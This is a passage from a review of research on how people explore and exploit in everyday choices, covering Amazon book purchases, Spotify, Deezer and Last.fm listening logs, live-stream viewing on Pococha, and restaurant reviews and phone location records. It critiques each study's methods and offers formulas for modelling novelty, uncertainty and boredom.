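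Enjoyment might also have risen because readers came to like whatever they had chosen, a tendency known as coherency maximisation, without choosing any better. That would raise their own ratings over time, but not other people's ratings of the books they picked. Gong and colleagues found that the average Goodreads rating of the chosen books also rose with the number of books read, but the correlation was only 0.034, which is weak evidence against this explanation. Readers could also have moved towards well-rated books because Amazon's recommendations improved over the years. Even if readers did learn to choose better, they need not have explored on purpose.

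### Jumps towards books with few or divided ratings

The most direct test of directed exploration in the Amazon data uses Goodreads ratings. Gong and colleagues treated a book as more uncertain if it had few ratings or if its ratings varied widely. Readers' jumps to such books were longer. Books with more varied ratings also tended to have lower average ratings, but the association between variance and jump length held when the researchers controlled for the average.

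Customers on Amazon's product pages did not see the Goodreads figures. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that readers could easily look the figures up and that they are good proxies for how well known and how enjoyable a book is. The second argument is more convincing, because a book with many ratings on Goodreads probably has many on Amazon, which displays its own reviews. But Goodreads opened only in 2007, so customers could not have consulted it during the first decade of the Amazon records. The researchers also collected the rating totals later, and a book may have had far fewer ratings when somebody bought it.

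A more serious difficulty is that the analysis compares chosen books only with one another. Testing for an uncertainty bonus also requires knowing which books readers passed over, because a correlation between few ratings and long jumps can arise without any preference for uncertain books. A history of Baltic lighthouses has few ratings and an unusual synopsis, so it is a long jump from nearly every other book, while a popular thriller has thousands of ratings and many close neighbours. If obscure books are generally more isolated, a customer who picked at random from the whole catalogue would show the same pattern. Researchers could check whether readers favoured books with fewer ratings by comparing each chosen book with others at a similar distance from the reader's previous one.

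### What the uncertainty bonus adds to the models

Gong and colleagues also compared a Gaussian process model with and without an uncertainty bonus. The scores use the same pseudo-$R^2$ as in the Deliveroo section, where a score of 0 means chance-level prediction.

| Model | Amazon | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation only | 0.015 | 0.116 |
| Generalisation and uncertainty bonus | 0.107 | 0.165 |

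The scores in the two columns can't be compared directly because the number of options differed. On Amazon the models had to distinguish the chosen book from a single alternative, so chance is 50 percent. A score of 0.015 means the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 50.5 percent, and 0.107 corresponds to about 53.8 percent. The experiment had 225 options, so chance is 0.44 percent. The scores there correspond to roughly 0.8 percent without the bonus, about twice chance, and 1.1 percent with it, about two and a half times chance.

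The larger gain, on Amazon, is less reliable. The model compared each actual choice with a single alternative, an invented book with the average features of all books, and Gong and colleagues warn that this kind of alternative can bias the comparison. An average book is closer in its features to most books than they are to one another, so a bonus for unfamiliarity would tend to favour the actual choice even if readers chose at random.

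The researchers did not fit the Amazon models to the data, either. Following the Deliveroo study, they set the generalisation parameter $\lambda$, the temperature $\tau$ and the bonus weight $\beta$ to 1 for every reader. This gave the model with a bonus no extra freedom to fit noise, but it also means they did not estimate how strong the bonus is. With $\lambda=1$, the kernel from the first section assigns a similarity of 0.50 to two books at the average consecutive distance and 0.43 to two at the average random distance. The model barely distinguished a typical next book from a random one, so its score of 0.015 is a poor guide to how much readers generalise.

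In the experiment, the researchers knew all the options, fitted the parameters to each participant and scored the models on choices left out of the fitting. The gain from 0.116 to 0.165 is therefore good evidence that the bonus captures something about how people moved around the grid.

### Uncertainty or novelty

The bonus is harder to interpret. As with the restaurants, the model treats the options least like a person's past choices as the most uncertain, so the bonus would fit equally well if a participant wanted to find out whether she likes science fiction or if she clicked on the far corner of the grid for variety.

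Experiments that separate novelty from uncertainty suggest that novelty matters at least as much. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, asked 122 people aged 8 to 27 to look for coins in hiding places. From the second round on, participants had seen two of the three hiding places before, but the odds changed every round, so a familiar place started each round as uncertain as a new one. When two places had nearly the same expected value, participants chose the more novel one 58.7 percent of the time and the more uncertain one 46.2 percent of the time (41.9 percent among adults). Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for money were drawn to novel parts of the environment even where exploring did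 not help them.

If readers behave similarly, the $\beta$ in the book study could reflect an appetite for novelty, perhaps reduced by some dislike of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues argue that the two halves of their study support each other, since the grid had no recommendations or popularity rankings that could have produced the result. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that Amazon's interface is responsible, but it doesn't separate novelty from uncertainty, because the models measure uncertainty by distance in both halves. A better test would offer readers a novel but fairly safe book (one in an unfamiliar genre that nearly everyone with their tastes has enjoyed) alongside a familiar but uncertain one (in their usual genre, but divisive among such readers).

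### Curious readers

The experiment also included a questionnaire on five kinds of curiosity. Two of these were joyous exploration, which is the desire for new knowledge and the pleasure of finding it, and thrill seeking, which is a willingness to take risks for intense or varied experiences. Gong and colleagues estimated the uncertainty bonus $\beta$ and the temperature $\tau$ separately for each participant and regressed both on the five traits, controlling for age. People who scored higher on joyous exploration had a larger uncertainty bonus (standardised coefficient 0.229, p = 0.005) and a slightly lower temperature (−0.160, p = 0.049). People who scored higher on thrill seeking had a higher temperature (0.200, p = 0.015). The researchers interpreted these results as linking joyous exploration to directed exploration and thrill seeking to random exploration.

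Five traits and two parameters give ten coefficients, and a standard correction for ten tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.005. Only the link between joyous exploration and $\beta$ comes close, with a p-value right at that limit. The temperature is also ambiguous. Gong and colleagues argue that its correlation with stable personality traits shows that it reflects more than inattention. But people who enjoy risk may also click more carelessly, in which case thrill seeking would predict decision noise as well as exploration.

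Other researchers have had trouble finding such links. Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, gave 820 people 15 personality measures and nine tasks. Thrill seeking was among the best predictors of how people sought information, but joyous exploration was not. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, gave people three bandit tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. The reliability of the directed-exploration estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions. A combined measure of directed exploration correlated at 0.15 with self-reported curiosity, which was not statistically significant.

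One of those bandit tasks used 200 choices per session, while Gong and colleagues estimated three parameters from 15. They ran the fitting procedure 100 times and got stable values, but this shows only that the procedure gives consistent results on the same data. The same participant might get a quite different $\beta$ from another 15 choices. Even if her $\beta$ were stable across sets of choices, it might not reveal much about her behaviour elsewhere. In *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, a study of 678 people, individual differences within each task persisted over a month but did not carry over from one task to another.

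The participants' enjoyment ratings suggest that the curiosity result may reflect exploitation. People high in joyous exploration enjoyed the synopses more overall, mainly because they gave higher ratings to books unlike the one they had just read. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that curiosity makes exploration rewarding. But if curious people reliably enjoy unfamiliar books, and know this about themselves, they can choose such books because they expect to like them. A model that predicts enjoyment only from similarity to past successes would misclassify this exploitation as an uncertainty bonus.

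These results don't apply to the Amazon customers, who filled in no questionnaire. UC Davis, where the study's senior author works, reported in a news article that more curious Amazon shoppers were more likely to try something completely different, but the study has no measure of their curiosity apart from the books they rated.

### One reader over 23 years

Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, used a similar approach on a single reader. Charles Darwin kept a record of his reading from 1837 to 1860, and the analysis covers 647 entries for English non-fiction. Murdock and colleagues had the full texts, so they did not have to rely on synopses. They described each book as a mixture of 80 topics and calculated how surprising it was after what he had read before:

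$$D=\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of topic $i$ in the new book, and $p_i$ is its share in the previous book or its average share in all the books Darwin had read before. The baseline was Darwin's own list in shuffled order, with no book appearing before its publication. From one book to the next, the average surprise was 10.78 bits, compared with 11.41 in the shuffled lists. Darwin therefore tended to follow a book with a related one, more than his having favourite subjects would explain. The comparison with random pairs on Amazon cannot establish such a tendency.

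Darwin's choices became more surprising over time, whereas the Amazon readers' jumps became very slightly shorter. A statistical model that used no information about his life dated the main change in book-to-book surprise to 16 September 1854, a week after he noted in his journal that he had begun sorting his notes on species. From then on, his choices were more surprising than the shuffled lists. Theories of exploration generally predict the opposite order, exploration first and exploitation later. Murdock and colleagues suggest that Darwin may have done his early exploring before 1837, or that he needed expertise before he could explore widely.

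Darwin's aims had also changed. By 1854 he was gathering material for what became *On the Origin of Species*, and he may have had little doubt that a book on an unfamiliar subject would be useful. Amazon readers can switch to a very different subject for the same reason. Someone who has just bought a house may follow six detective novels with a plumbing manual because she wants to learn about plumbing, not to find out whether she enjoys manuals.

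## Music and live-stream viewing logs

People may play the same song dozens of times, so a listening log can show both the first play and what the listener did afterwards. It can also hold tens of thousands of choices per person, compared with about eight orders per customer in the Deliveroo data. Researchers have used these logs to measure how often people play new music, who does so most, and when. They have rarely estimated how unsure listeners were about a song before playing it, so most results describe novelty, which may or may not come from a wish to learn.

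### What the logs record

The streaming service Deezer logs the time and length of each play, the listener's device and city, and whether the listener or an algorithm chose the song, according to *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*. *Ex2Vec* (2023) notes that playing a song takes far less time and money than watching a film or buying a product, so people can explore more freely.

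Researchers usually discard plays shorter than 30 seconds, the length at which a play typically earns a payment. This removes accidental taps, but also the quickest kind of exploration. A listener who tries a song and rejects it after 20 seconds may have learned all she wanted to know, but the cleaned log omits that play.

Researchers compute several measures of novelty and variety from the remaining plays. The table shows how each measure would change if a listener returned to songs she loved ten years ago, or played fifty new songs that sound like her current favourites.

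| Measure | Definition | Back to old favourites | Fifty new sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Share of plays that go to tracks she has never played before | Does not rise | Rises |
| Weekly turnover | Share of plays that go to tracks she did not play the week before | Rises | Rises |
| Genre entry | Number of genres she plays for the first time | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Taste distance | Gap between this month's average track and that of the previous six months | Rises if her taste has changed | Hardly changes |
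| Diversity | How evenly her listening spreads across genres | Depends on the songs | Does not rise |

A common measure of diversity is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of her tracks that belong to genre $c$. Someone who divides her listening equally among four genres scores 1.39, and someone with 85 percent in one genre and 5 percent in each of three others scores 0.59. Neither entropy nor any measure in the table takes account of what the listener expected or how sure she was.

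### Spotify listeners from 2016 to 2019

*The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) followed 100,000 American subscribers over four years and more than 8 billion plays. After 10,000 plays, the average listener had heard 2,668 different tracks, so about 27 percent of those plays were first listens. People kept adding new tracks, though repeats made up a growing share of their listening. If the average listener had been picking at random from a fixed collection of 2,668 tracks, they would have heard nearly all of it by 10,000 plays, and first listens would have almost stopped.

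Discoveries came in bursts. Mok and colleagues measured the gap between each listener's weeks with many discoveries (the 75th percentile) and weeks with few (the 25th). The median gap was 13 percentage points for listeners aged 18 to 24 and 22 points for those aged 55 to 64. When they shuffled the order of each person's tracks, the gaps shrank to 9 and 14 points. Weeks with many discoveries also tended to follow one another. These patterns may reflect phases of curiosity, or they may come from albums, since a listener who plays a new 15-track album makes 15 discoveries in an hour, and shuffling breaks up albums.

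In December, Christmas music accounted for 2.8 percent of discoveries in the youngest group and 6.6 percent in the oldest. Most of these listeners probably knew the songs already, so curiosity is unlikely to explain these discoveries.

Mok and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that older listeners explore more. The number of different tracks played was 16 percent of total plays among people aged 18 to 24 and about 26 percent among those over 35. However, much of the difference may come from false first tries, as in the Deliveroo log, where something new to the log is already familiar to the person. A 50-year-old who plays a hit from the 1980s has probably known it for decades, even if it is new to a record that starts in 2016. Two of the study's findings fit this explanation. All age groups discovered music released since 2014 at about the same rate, so the gap came from older music.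 The number of older tracks that people discovered also kept falling over the four years, as it would if they were working through songs they remembered. Mok and colleagues instead attribute the age gap to young people's lack of interest in old music, which may also contribute.

More recent work partly addresses this problem by requiring a longer listening history. *Before They Were Cool* (2026), which uses the records of 594,415 people on the music-tracking site Last.fm, counts someone as new to an artist only if they had at least six months of recorded listening before first playing that artist. This requirement still can't rule out that they had already heard the artist on the radio.

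Exploration and diversity were almost unrelated on Spotify, with a correlation of 0.15 from week to week and 0.19 over the whole four years. Younger listeners discovered less but had more diverse taste. Mok and colleagues illustrate the difference with a film-music enthusiast who constantly seeks out new soundtracks, and a listener who sticks to one playlist of hardcore, K-pop and bossa nova. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that in a newer study of more than 40,000 Last.fm users, people's listening narrowed as they got older. This fits the Spotify result, since older Spotify listeners also kept to a narrower range of music, even though they played more tracks that had not appeared in their logs before.

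### Do people who say they want new music play more of it?

A survey can help show whether people who play new music want to explore. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) combined a year of Deezer logs with a survey of 4,070 users, who rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them. The researchers call any first play of a track a discovery, and use "exploration" only for discovering tracks in a genre the listener had not played before. They sorted tracks into 128 genres according to how often users put them in the same playlists. They used each person's first six months of logs to establish which genres that person knew, then counted the new genres that person played in the following week.

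People who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music entered slightly more new groups, about 8.5 for those who answered 4 and 7 for those who answered 1. Across all users the correlation was only 0.06. Stated interest correlated more strongly with the diversity of the first six months of listening, at 0.19, but still left more than 96 percent of the variation unexplained.

The weak link does not show that people misjudge their own curiosity, because the measure of exploration has two problems. Discoveries come in bursts, so a single week is a poor guide to how much someone usually explores. If stable differences between people accounted for only a quarter of the variation in that week's count, a correlation of 0.06 would correspond to one of 0.12 with their usual level, which is still small. More seriously, Moscati and colleagues dropped every track that a user played only once during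 the year, to ensure that the user was familiar with the tracks that remained. A listener who sampled ten new genres, disliked them all and never returned to them would appear not to have explored at all. The study therefore measures only successful exploration, and curious people may differ most from others in how many unsuccessful attempts they will tolerate.

The order in which people played tracks from a new group is more informative. The first track was about 26 percent more popular than the group's average (on a logarithmic scale), and later ones were less popular. Early tracks were also less typical of the group. In the researchers' regression, the first track was about 9 percent further from the group's centre than an average track, and listeners moved to more typical music from about the fourth track.

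Listeners would find out faster whether they like a genre by starting with a typical track, because it resembles more of the genre. Instead, they seem to start with well-known songs on the edge of a genre, perhaps because these are close to music they already like. Moscati and colleagues suggest that listeners may be moving over from a familiar group. This pattern fits generalisation well and gives little support to the idea that people are drawn to whatever they are most uncertain about. It also fits the simpler explanation that people come across popular songs more often.

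### Travel and lockdowns

New surroundings might prompt people to explore, because what they learned at home may no longer apply. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (Kim, Askin and Evans, 2023) examined 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. Each song was a point in a space where songs that people play in the same session lie close together. A listener's taste in a given month was the average position of the songs she played, and her exploration was the distance between that average and the one for the previous six months.

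People's taste in music changed more in months when they travelled further from home, and it shifted towards the music of the place they visited. It also changed during lockdowns. Kim and colleagues compared South Africa, which imposed a strict national lockdown in March 2020, with Australia, which did not. They measured taste distance on a scale from 0 (the same mix of music as before) to 1 (a completely different mix), and it rose by 0.023 more in South Africa.

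The lockdown comparison is the stronger evidence that disruption itself changes listening, because listeners did not choose to be locked down, although it covers only one pair of countries. It is weaker evidence of exploration, because listening can change for other reasons. A person who no longer commutes or goes to the gym may stop playing her commuting and workout music, which shifts her average even if she plays nothing new. Someone who turns for comfort to albums she last played two years ago is also counted as exploring. A visitor to Rio de Janeiro may hear samba in every bar and play it later because she already knows she likes it. The journal version of *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration* controls for the share of plays that came from Deezer's recommendations, which addresses one rival explanation but not these.

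### Live streams and the effect of availability

Music is available at any time, but viewers of live streams can watch only the people who are on air. *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions* (Matsui, Fujikawa and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects exploration on Pococha, an app where viewers chat with streamers and send them paid gifts. The data cover 584 million viewing records from 2.2 million users in Japan in 2020 and 2021. The paper's "turnover rate" is the share of sessions with a streamer the viewer has never watched before, which corresponds to the discovery rate in the table above.

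In their first two months on the app, viewers spent more than 70 percent of their sessions on new streamers. The share settled at around 40 percent after about 24 weeks. When Matsui and colleagues applied the same measure to Last.fm records, with tracks in place of streamers, the share settled sooner, at about 25 percent. They believe real-time interaction accounts for some of the difference.

The comparison cannot isolate that effect. The music data count a new song by a favourite band as new, but a new broadcast by a favourite streamer isn't counted as new in the viewing data, so counting artists instead of tracks would probably widen the gap in the final levels. Music listeners may settle down in fewer weeks simply because they make far more choices each week. The data contain about 46,000 plays per listener over up to seven years, compared with about 265 sessions per viewer over two years,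 so this difference would appear even if both groups learned equally fast from each choice. The early weeks of the music data also include false first tries, since listeners already knew plenty of songs when they joined Last.fm.

Changes over the day give a better indication of the effect of live availability. The share of sessions that went to new streamers varied by about 10 percentage points between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. It peaked at 3 a.m., three hours after the number of viewers per streamer did, and the two daily patterns had a correlation of 0.91 after allowing for this delay. But two smooth daily cycles will nearly always line up well at some delay. When Matsui and colleagues adjusted for differences between users, the correlation was still 0.87, but the best-fitting delay changed from 3 to −10 hours. This makes it hard to believe that having more viewers per streamer causes exploration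 three hours later.

A viewer may also try someone new late at night because her favourites are off air. The log records this as exploration, although she might have watched a favourite if she could. In live streaming, researchers can reconstruct who was on air at any moment. Matsui and colleagues had the streamers' broadcasting records, but related exploration only to hourly totals of viewers and streamers. Comparing each viewer's choices when her favourites were and were not on air would show how much of the 40 percent is voluntary.

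The study also links exploration to loyalty. Pococha gives a streamer the status of a viewer's "Oshi", or favourite, when the viewer meets certain targets within a month. The average share of sessions with new streamers fell from 92 percent in the month before viewers got their first Oshi to 72 percent in the month they got one. This looks like a search that ends in a good find, as in Feynman's restaurant problem. However, the usual way to qualify requires at least three visits to the same streamer and three hours of viewing, so the share would tend to fall whatever the viewer's reasons. People also still tried many other streamers after finding a favourite, since the share only fell to 72 percent.

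### Boredom and the return of interest

In a bandit problem, people abandon an option because they have learned that another is better, but listeners also abandon songs they love. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), as summarised in *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022), found that the gaps between repeat plays tend to grow until people move on to something else, and interpreted this as increasing boredom.

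Interest can also rise before it falls. Psychologists call the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly the mere exposure effect. Sguerra and colleagues looked for it in seven albums released on the same day in November 2021, so that few listeners would already know the songs. For each of the first 40 times a song came on, they recorded whether the listener let it play for at least 30 seconds. They fitted the probability of doing so at the $x$th exposure with

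$$P(x)=\Phi(0.7952+0.0048x-0.0002x^2)$$

which peaks at $x=12$. The rise is very small. On this curve the probability is 79 percent at the second exposure, 79.5 percent at the twelfth and about 75 percent at the fortieth. For classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew, it declined from the start.

In their 2022 study, Sguerra and colleagues left the first exposure out of their curves because people may play a new song once out of curiosity. They considered the second exposure a better sign of interest. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) also found that first listens differ from later ones, and treats the later ones as more representative of preference. But the 2022 study included only people who encountered a song 40 times within two months, most of them fans of the artist. Its curve shows how enthusiasm fades among people who liked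 the music enough to keep listening, not what happens after a typical first try.

A long gap between plays is also hard to interpret because it may be a sign of boredom or may let boredom wear off, as *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* notes. Plays cluster at regular intervals, including 24 hours, which suggests that routine brings people back to some songs. A burst of plays may be equally misleading, because a person's usual taste and an "addiction" to particular artists can produce similar logs over a short period. *Taste or Addiction?* (2017) therefore models listening as a mixture of the two.

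Some favourite songs hardly wear out. *Listening to the same songs on a loop* (2018), from the University of Michigan Survey Research Center, describes a survey in which about 86 percent of participants played their favourite song daily or a few times a week, and 60 percent played it several times in a row. This result covers only favourites, so it does not contradict the general decline, but it shows that people tire of different songs at different rates. A value learner will therefore be wrong about many songs if it treats the end of a run of plays as dislike, and if it treats another play as a sign of liking, it has to allow for people replaying songs out of habit.

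### What a test for directed exploration would need

Boredom and mere exposure also interfere with one of the exploration signatures, the drop in choices of a new option once it has proved exactly as good as expected. Boredom alone would produce the same drop, while growing familiarity could hide it. A test has to estimate these influences together, for example by giving each available song $i$ at time $t$ the score

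$$U_{it}=m_{it}+\beta s_{it}+\gamma n_{it}-\delta b_{it}+\kappa r_{it}$$

and using softmax to turn the scores into choice probabilities. Here $m_{it}$ is how much the listener expects to like the song and $s_{it}$ is how unsure she is. The other terms stand for how novel the song is ($n_{it}$), how tired of it she is from recent plays ($b_{it}$), and how prominently the app displays it ($r_{it}$). Directed exploration means that $\beta$ is above zero when the other terms are in the model.

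Existing logs record the time of every play, so they are a good source for $b_{it}$, and they can approximate $n_{it}$ if they go back far enough. Measuring $r_{it}$ requires a log that includes the songs on the screen that the listener passed over. Ideally, the platform would also randomize the order of the songs on the screen, as in the recommendation experiments discussed later. The hardest terms to measure are $m_{it}$ and $s_{it}$. Researchers could estimate them from a listener's past plays with a Gaussian process, as Schulz and colleagues did with restaurants, but uncertainty would again be nearly the same as unfamiliarity. It would be better to ask a sample of listeners, before they play a song, how much they expect to like it and how sure they are. Ratings afterwards would show whether their uncertainty fell. None of the listening and viewing studies above collected all of these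 data.

The closest approach is a laboratory experiment by Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), *Learning by consuming in the lab*, in which 140 people each chose among four musical styles 50 times. After each choice, they heard a one-minute sample of that style and rated it out of ten. Sixty-eight participants chose among familiar styles, such as rap and classical music, and the other 72 chose among traditional music from four continents. The researchers used the ratings to estimate what each participant expected from each style and how uncertain she was, while allowing enjoyment to decline with repetition.

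Participants passed over the style they were predicted to enjoy most 61.5 percent of the time with unfamiliar music and 44.7 percent with familiar music. Their choices also became less random over the 50 rounds. Both results are consistent with random exploration, but people who barely know the four styles may also be worse at predicting what they will enjoy, which would make their choices look more random even if they weren't exploring. Exploring early brought no lasting benefit with unfamiliar music. People who sampled widely in the first 12 rounds gave the same average rating over the whole session, 4.87, as those who did not.

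However, the model has no uncertainty bonus. It assumes that a participant's choices are equally random across all four styles, regardless of how much she knows about each one. The experiment therefore does not show whether people sought out the styles they were least sure about. The researchers could test this with their existing data by adding a term for the uncertainty they estimated for each style in each round.

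## Restaurant visits, reviews and location records

Delivery companies and music services log every order or play, but nobody keeps a comparable record of restaurant visits. Researchers infer these visits from reviews, phone locations and check-ins (posts on an app that share a person's location). These sources capture the in-person meals that delivery logs miss, but they also omit many visits, often the routine ones, which makes people look more adventurous than they are.

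### How researchers infer a visit

A review gives the place, the date and a rating, but diners are unlikely to review a restaurant every time they return, so a review history is closer to a list of first visits than a record of every visit. Many reviewers also post too few reviews to show how their choices change. Ni, Denizci Guillet and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling a Hidden Driver of Online Rating Bias*, collected 651,665 reviews of 773 restaurants in Guangzhou from the Chinese platform Dianping. Only about 19 percent of the reviews came from people with at least five reviews in the sample.

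Check-ins have worse gaps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *On the Validity of Geosocial Mobility Traces*, tracked 244 users of the check-in app Foursquare by GPS for an average of two weeks, and counted any stay of at least six minutes as a visit. Of the 30,835 visits, 89 percent had no matching check-in. For about 60 percent of users, five places accounted for more than half of the missing check-ins. Missing check-ins were most common at workplaces, shops and places to eat. In addition, 75 percent of check-ins matched no visit. Foursquare awarded badges for activities such as checking in at five different coffee shops, and users with more badges made a larger share of their check-ins from over 500 metres away. Users seeking badges could therefore appear to have tried coffee shops they never visited.

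Phone location records don't depend on what people choose to post. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Potentials and Limitations of Large-scale, Individual-level Mobile Location Data for Food Acquisition*, used 286 million GPS records from Jacksonville, Florida, to study visits to food shops, and the same method would work for restaurants. They identified stays of at least five minutes within a 100-metre radius, then matched each stay to a small shop within 50 metres or a big-box store within 200. Tightening these distance limits excludes people who were only next door but also misses real visits. Lyu and colleagues warn that such data may substantially undercount visits, and *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (2026) lists sensor errors, operating-system restrictions and missing GPS fixes among the causes of distorted or missing records.

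Both kinds of mistake create false first tries, as do order logs that cover only a short period. For example, if a regular customer's phone places her in the café next door, she appears to have tried somewhere new.

### Good rivals and the best restaurant

Reviews can still show how people choose among nearby restaurants. In *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which also reused the Deliveroo orders, Otto, Devine and colleagues examined 53,118 choices by 4,591 Yelp users in eight North American metropolitan areas. Each user had written at least 100 reviews. The researchers treated every review as a choice among restaurants of the same category in the same neighbourhood, and reconstructed the star ratings that Yelp would have displayed on the day of the review.

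Users' odds of choosing the top-rated restaurant were about 8 percent lower when the average rating in the set was one unit higher. Otto and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 565,661 Yelp check-ins and in the Deliveroo orders. However, they report the same coefficient (−0.018) and the same interval for both datasets, which is probably an error, so the size of at least one of these effects is uncertain.

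This result doesn't require anything unusual about how people value restaurants. Suppose a neighbourhood has three pizzerias, the best with 4.5 stars, and people choose by softmax with star ratings as values and a temperature of 0.5. The best one gets 79 percent of the customers if both rivals have 3.5 stars, but 58 percent if both have 4, because the alternatives are better.

A stricter test compares only the two best restaurants. Under softmax with fixed values, the ratio of their choice probabilities is

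$$\frac{P(1)}{P(2)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\tau}\right)$$

The other restaurants do not appear in this formula, so their quality should not affect the ratio, but in the Yelp data it did. Among choices that went to one of the top two, the best restaurant's share fell as the lower-rated restaurants improved, in both the reviews and the check-ins. A narrowing gap between the top two could partly explain this, since it shrank slightly as the average rose (a rank correlation of −0.17).

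Otto and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people judge a restaurant relative to its neighbours, so a half-star advantage counts for less on a street full of good places. A model with fixed values cannot represent this, so its other parameters shift to compensate. Suppose the two best restaurants differ by half a star. With a temperature of 0.5, the better one gets 73 percent of the choices between them. If good neighbours make half a star count for only three-quarters as much, its share falls to 68 percent, and the fixed-value model needs a temperature of 0.67 to fit. Researchers might read the higher temperature as random exploration or as decision noise. If the restaurants that people chose instead had few reviews, the estimated uncertainty bonus could also rise. The Deliveroo finding that customers explore differently in cities with better restaurants might also reflect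 relative judgement rather than a difference in exploration.

The laboratory part of the study makes exploration an unlikely explanation. Its participants made hypothetical choices from Yelp listings, so choosing a restaurant taught them nothing about it. They too picked the top-rated restaurant less often when the average rating was higher. For each one-unit increase in the average rating, they also expected 2.7 points less satisfaction, on a 100-point scale, from a restaurant of a given rating.

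The Yelp choices also show no obvious taste for uncertainty. Users chose the top-rated restaurant more often when it had more reviews, whereas an uncertainty bonus would favour one with fewer. But restaurants get reviews because people visit them, so a well-located restaurant would have both more reviews and more customers regardless of how diners felt about uncertainty.

### What a first rating measures

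Expectations also affect what people report after a meal. Yelp users rated a restaurant higher relative to its existing average when neighbouring restaurants had better ratings. Otto and colleagues suggest that a rating partly reflects how the meal compared with the diner's expectations, and that good restaurants nearby had lowered them.

Carrera, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Sosa (2026), in *The Bright Side of Lower Quality*, studied how diners choose restaurants separately from how they experience them. According to IESE Insight's *Cheap and cheerful?*, they used several years of TripAdvisor and The Fork reviews by diners in Barcelona and Paris, and estimated the quality each diner was used to based on past ratings by that diner and others. Diners were loss-averse when choosing, in that falling below their usual standard hurt a restaurant's appeal more than exceeding it helped. After eating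 at a lower-quality restaurant, though, they were much less disappointed than the drop in quality would suggest. Carrera and colleagues conclude that diners lower their expectations once they have chosen such a restaurant.

The mild disappointment may have another explanation. Someone who usually goes to 4-star restaurants but picks a 3.5-star one may know something the average rating doesn't show, such as a friend's advice that the place does her favourite dish well. She would then enjoy it more than most customers do, without any change in expectations. The loss of a Michelin star offers a cleaner comparison, because the guide's inspectors decide which restaurants lose stars. *Can Lower(ed) Expert Opinions Lead to Better Consumer Ratings?* compares such restaurants in Great Britain and Ireland between 2010 and 2020 with combinations of similar restaurants. Losing stars raised their TripAdvisor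 ratings. The analysis supports lower expectations as the explanation and rules out a change in the mix of customers, but cannot entirely rule out better service.

A simple formula shows the consequence for anyone who uses ratings to learn what a person likes. Suppose a diner's rating is

$$r=q+\kappa(q-e)$$

where $q$ is how good the meal was for her, $e$ is how good she expected it to be, and $\kappa$ is the weight she gives to the surprise. Let $\kappa$ be 0.5. She expects an unfamiliar restaurant to deserve 3.4 stars, finds that it deserves 3.8, and gives it 4.0. On her second visit she expects 3.8, gets 3.8 and gives it 3.8. If glowing reviews had led her to expect 4.6 the first time, she would have given the same meal 3.4.

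Her first rating is therefore too high after a pleasant surprise and too low after a disappointment. If diners' expectations are right on average, these errors cancel out over many first visits, but they can still mislead a system that has only one rating from each person. If diners expect too little of lower-rated places, as Carrera and colleagues' account implies, their first ratings of those places will be too high on average. A diner may give an unfamiliar restaurant a good score only because it beat her low expectations, and still prefer her usual one.

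Variety might also raise ratings. Ni and colleagues treated reviews of Cantonese restaurants, which serve Guangzhou's local cuisine, as routine choices, and reviews of seven other Chinese cuisines as variety seeking. The non-local restaurants were rated 0.065 stars higher after adjustment for price, past average rating and several other factors. This advantage shrank as reviewers gained experience of non-local food and as restaurants aged, which fits the idea that novelty wears off.

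The definition is crude, because someone from Sichuan who eats Sichuan food every day in Guangzhou counts as a variety seeker. The advantage is also fragile. When Ni and colleagues compared ratings by the same reviewer, a person with no earlier non-local reviews gave a newly opened non-local restaurant a bonus of only about 0.04 stars. By their coefficients, this bonus disappears when the restaurant is about 14 months old, and the average age in the sample was 43 months. When the outcome is instead the gap between the rating and the restaurant's past average, the bonus starts at 0.09 stars and lasts about six years. Both bonuses are small compared with the one-star steps in which people usually give ratings.

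### Falling exploration without uncertainty

Phone records follow people to every kind of place, and they show the proportion of first visits declining over time. Song, Koren and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility*, reproduced this decline with what researchers now call the exploration and preferential return model. They used a year of phone-tower records from 3 million people and two weeks of hourly locations from another 1,000. In their model, a person who has already visited $S$ places goes somewhere new on her next move with probability

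$$P_{\text{new}}=\rho S^{-\gamma}$$

Otherwise she returns to a known place, choosing each with probability proportional to how often she has been there. Song and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 0.21 and the average $\rho$ at about 0.6. With those values, the chance that she goes somewhere new is 60 percent when she knows one place, 37 percent when she knows ten and 23 percent when she knows a hundred.

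Since $S$ rises by $P_{\text{new}}$ per move on average, the number of places after $n$ moves is roughly

$$S\approx\left[(1+\gamma)\rho n\right]^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

which gives about 29 places after 80 moves. Real records are not far off: *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns* (2026) cites an average of 80 visits to 20 places in a month of GPS data.

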